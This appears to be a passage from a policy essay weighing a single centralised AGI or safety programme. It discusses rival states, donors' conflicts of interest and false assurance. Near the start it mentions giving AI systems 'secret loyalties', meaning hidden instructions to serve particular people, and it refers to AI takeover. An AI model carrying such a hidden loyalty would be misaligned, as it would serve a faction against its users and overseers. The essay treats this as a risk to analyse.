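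Forethought's main worry is that a single project would make it easier for a small group to seize power. The project would work closely with one government, and no competitor would be able to match its systems or expose wrongdoing. The group could, for example, give the systems secret loyalties, which are hidden instructions to serve particular people. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that if progress were fast enough, the first project to build AGI could decide what happened to everyone else. The 2024 note tentatively concludes that centralisation would probably do more harm than good. It also says that how well a project is run matters more than how many projects there are, and that readers who think AI takeover is more likely might disagree with its conclusion.

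Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), worries more about how other countries would react. He made his case in a 2025 Economist article, which CAIS lists as *Dan warns against a Manhattan Project for AI*. The same month, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, he and two co-authors argued that a state would sabotage a rival's project if it expected the rival to gain a decisive advantage. Secrecy would offer little protection. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* points out that other powers could detect such a project from its electricity use and the movements of well-known researchers.

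Nearly all of this is about projects that build the most powerful systems. A programme that only did safety research would have only some of these problems.

| Problem with a single AGI project | Would a safety-only programme have it? |
|---|---|
| Rival states speed up or attack | Unlikely, if it is open and trains no leading models |
| Leaders can't pause for fear of losing | Only if it promises to win a race |
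| One group controls the strongest systems | No |
| Few independent experts remain to expose wrongdoing | Yes, if it hires most of them |
| Thieves have a single, richer target | Yes, if companies lend it their models |

Hammond's plan has most of these problems because it is only partly a safety programme. An institute that published its work and bought access to other people's models would have few of these problems. It could still employ so many of the field's experts that hardly anyone was left to criticise it.

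### The interests of funders

Researchers also find it hard to criticise the people who pay them, and AI safety depends on very few donors. Redwood Research got about $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The following summer, its chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face breach. According to The Next Web, Berger defends this arrangement by arguing that governments move slowly and AI companies shouldn't regulate themselves. The investigation supports his argument, since no public body had examined the breach first.

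The arrangement is still fragile because most of Coefficient's money comes from one couple. In 2024 their foundation stopped funding several causes, including research on whether digital minds could have moral status. Organisations that rely on one donor may also avoid work the donor dislikes, even if the donor never asks them to.

Money from AI companies' shareholders creates a sharper conflict of interest. If a safety group's finding led to stricter rules that cut Anthropic's value by 1 per cent, the founders' $112 billion pledge would shrink by about $1.1 billion, roughly what Coefficient expects to commit to safety in a year. Charities that hope to receive some of that money would share the loss, so they too have a reason to want the company to do well.

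Donors who work at an AI company could skew research without anyone giving an improper order. They may sincerely prefer the kinds of safety work their colleagues respect, and groups that want to halt AI development would then get little money. In drug research, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, which evaluates medical evidence, found that studies sponsored by manufacturers were about a third more likely than others to reach favourable conclusions. The bias in AI safety may be smaller, because a shareholder who gives to a charity has less control than a company that commissions a trial, but it may also be harder to detect in a field with so few reliable tests.

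The Next Web raises a different problem, that a fall in AI shares would cut the budget for scrutinising AI just when the need for it grew. A fall would cut the budget, but it would probably also slow the building of new systems and so reduce the need for scrutiny. It would be worse if a company's shares rose because it was cutting corners on safety, since donors who held those shares would have more money to give but would also lose more from an honest report.

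Donors could reduce their conflict of interest by handing their shares to independent trustees who sell them as soon as the lockup ends. Evaluators could refuse money from shareholders in any company they test. Public funding would remove the donors' interest, which may be the best argument for a state programme. But a government that wants its own companies to beat China's may not welcome bad news about them either.

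### False assurance

A programme could produce good research and still increase the danger if its existence persuaded people to go ahead with systems they would otherwise have delayed. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that someone builds a dangerous system, and a 10 per cent chance of disaster if they do. The overall risk of disaster is 5 per cent. If a safety programme cuts the chance of disaster from such a system to 6 per cent, but reassures people so much that the chance of someone building it rises to 90 per cent, the overall risk rises to 5.4 per cent.

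Cigarette filters are an example of this. From the 1950s, companies sold filtered and later "light" cigarettes to smokers who were worried about cancer. Many switched instead of quitting, and they inhaled more deeply or smoked more to get the same nicotine. The cigarettes did little or nothing to reduce disease. Tobacco companies had an interest in reassuring their customers, and AI companies would have a similar interest in pointing to a large government programme as proof that the problem was under control.

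No one seems to have measured whether safety research has this effect on AI policy, but Hammond's argument suggests how it could happen. He presents his project as an alternative to pausing work on more powerful models, and says AGI is coming "whether we like it or not" unless the whole world cracks down. A politician who accepted this could fund the project and feel that no further restraint was necessary. Wentworth worries about a more technical version of the same danger, in which alignment research is convincing but wrong.

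The best reply is that a large programme could also produce evidence that persuades people to stop. Hammond writes that if alignment is as hard as the pessimists believe, and the experiment doesn't kill everyone, his project would supply "a non-speculative basis for shutting it all down". A government that wanted to halt a training run now would have to rely on disputed theory, small experiments, or what the companies chose to tell it. A permanent programme with access to the strongest models could gather much better evidence than investigators who get six days after something has gone wrong.

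Its warnings would need to be credible, but a programme that depends on companies for access has a reason to play down its findings. One whose budget grows with public alarm has a reason to exaggerate them, and companies would be quick to point this out. Experiments that rival schools had agreed on in advance would help too, if the schools also agreed which results would justify a pause and the programme published all the results. Governments and companies would also have to say in advance how they would respond. If they refused to commit to anything, the programme might reassure the public even though it would have little power to slow anyone down.
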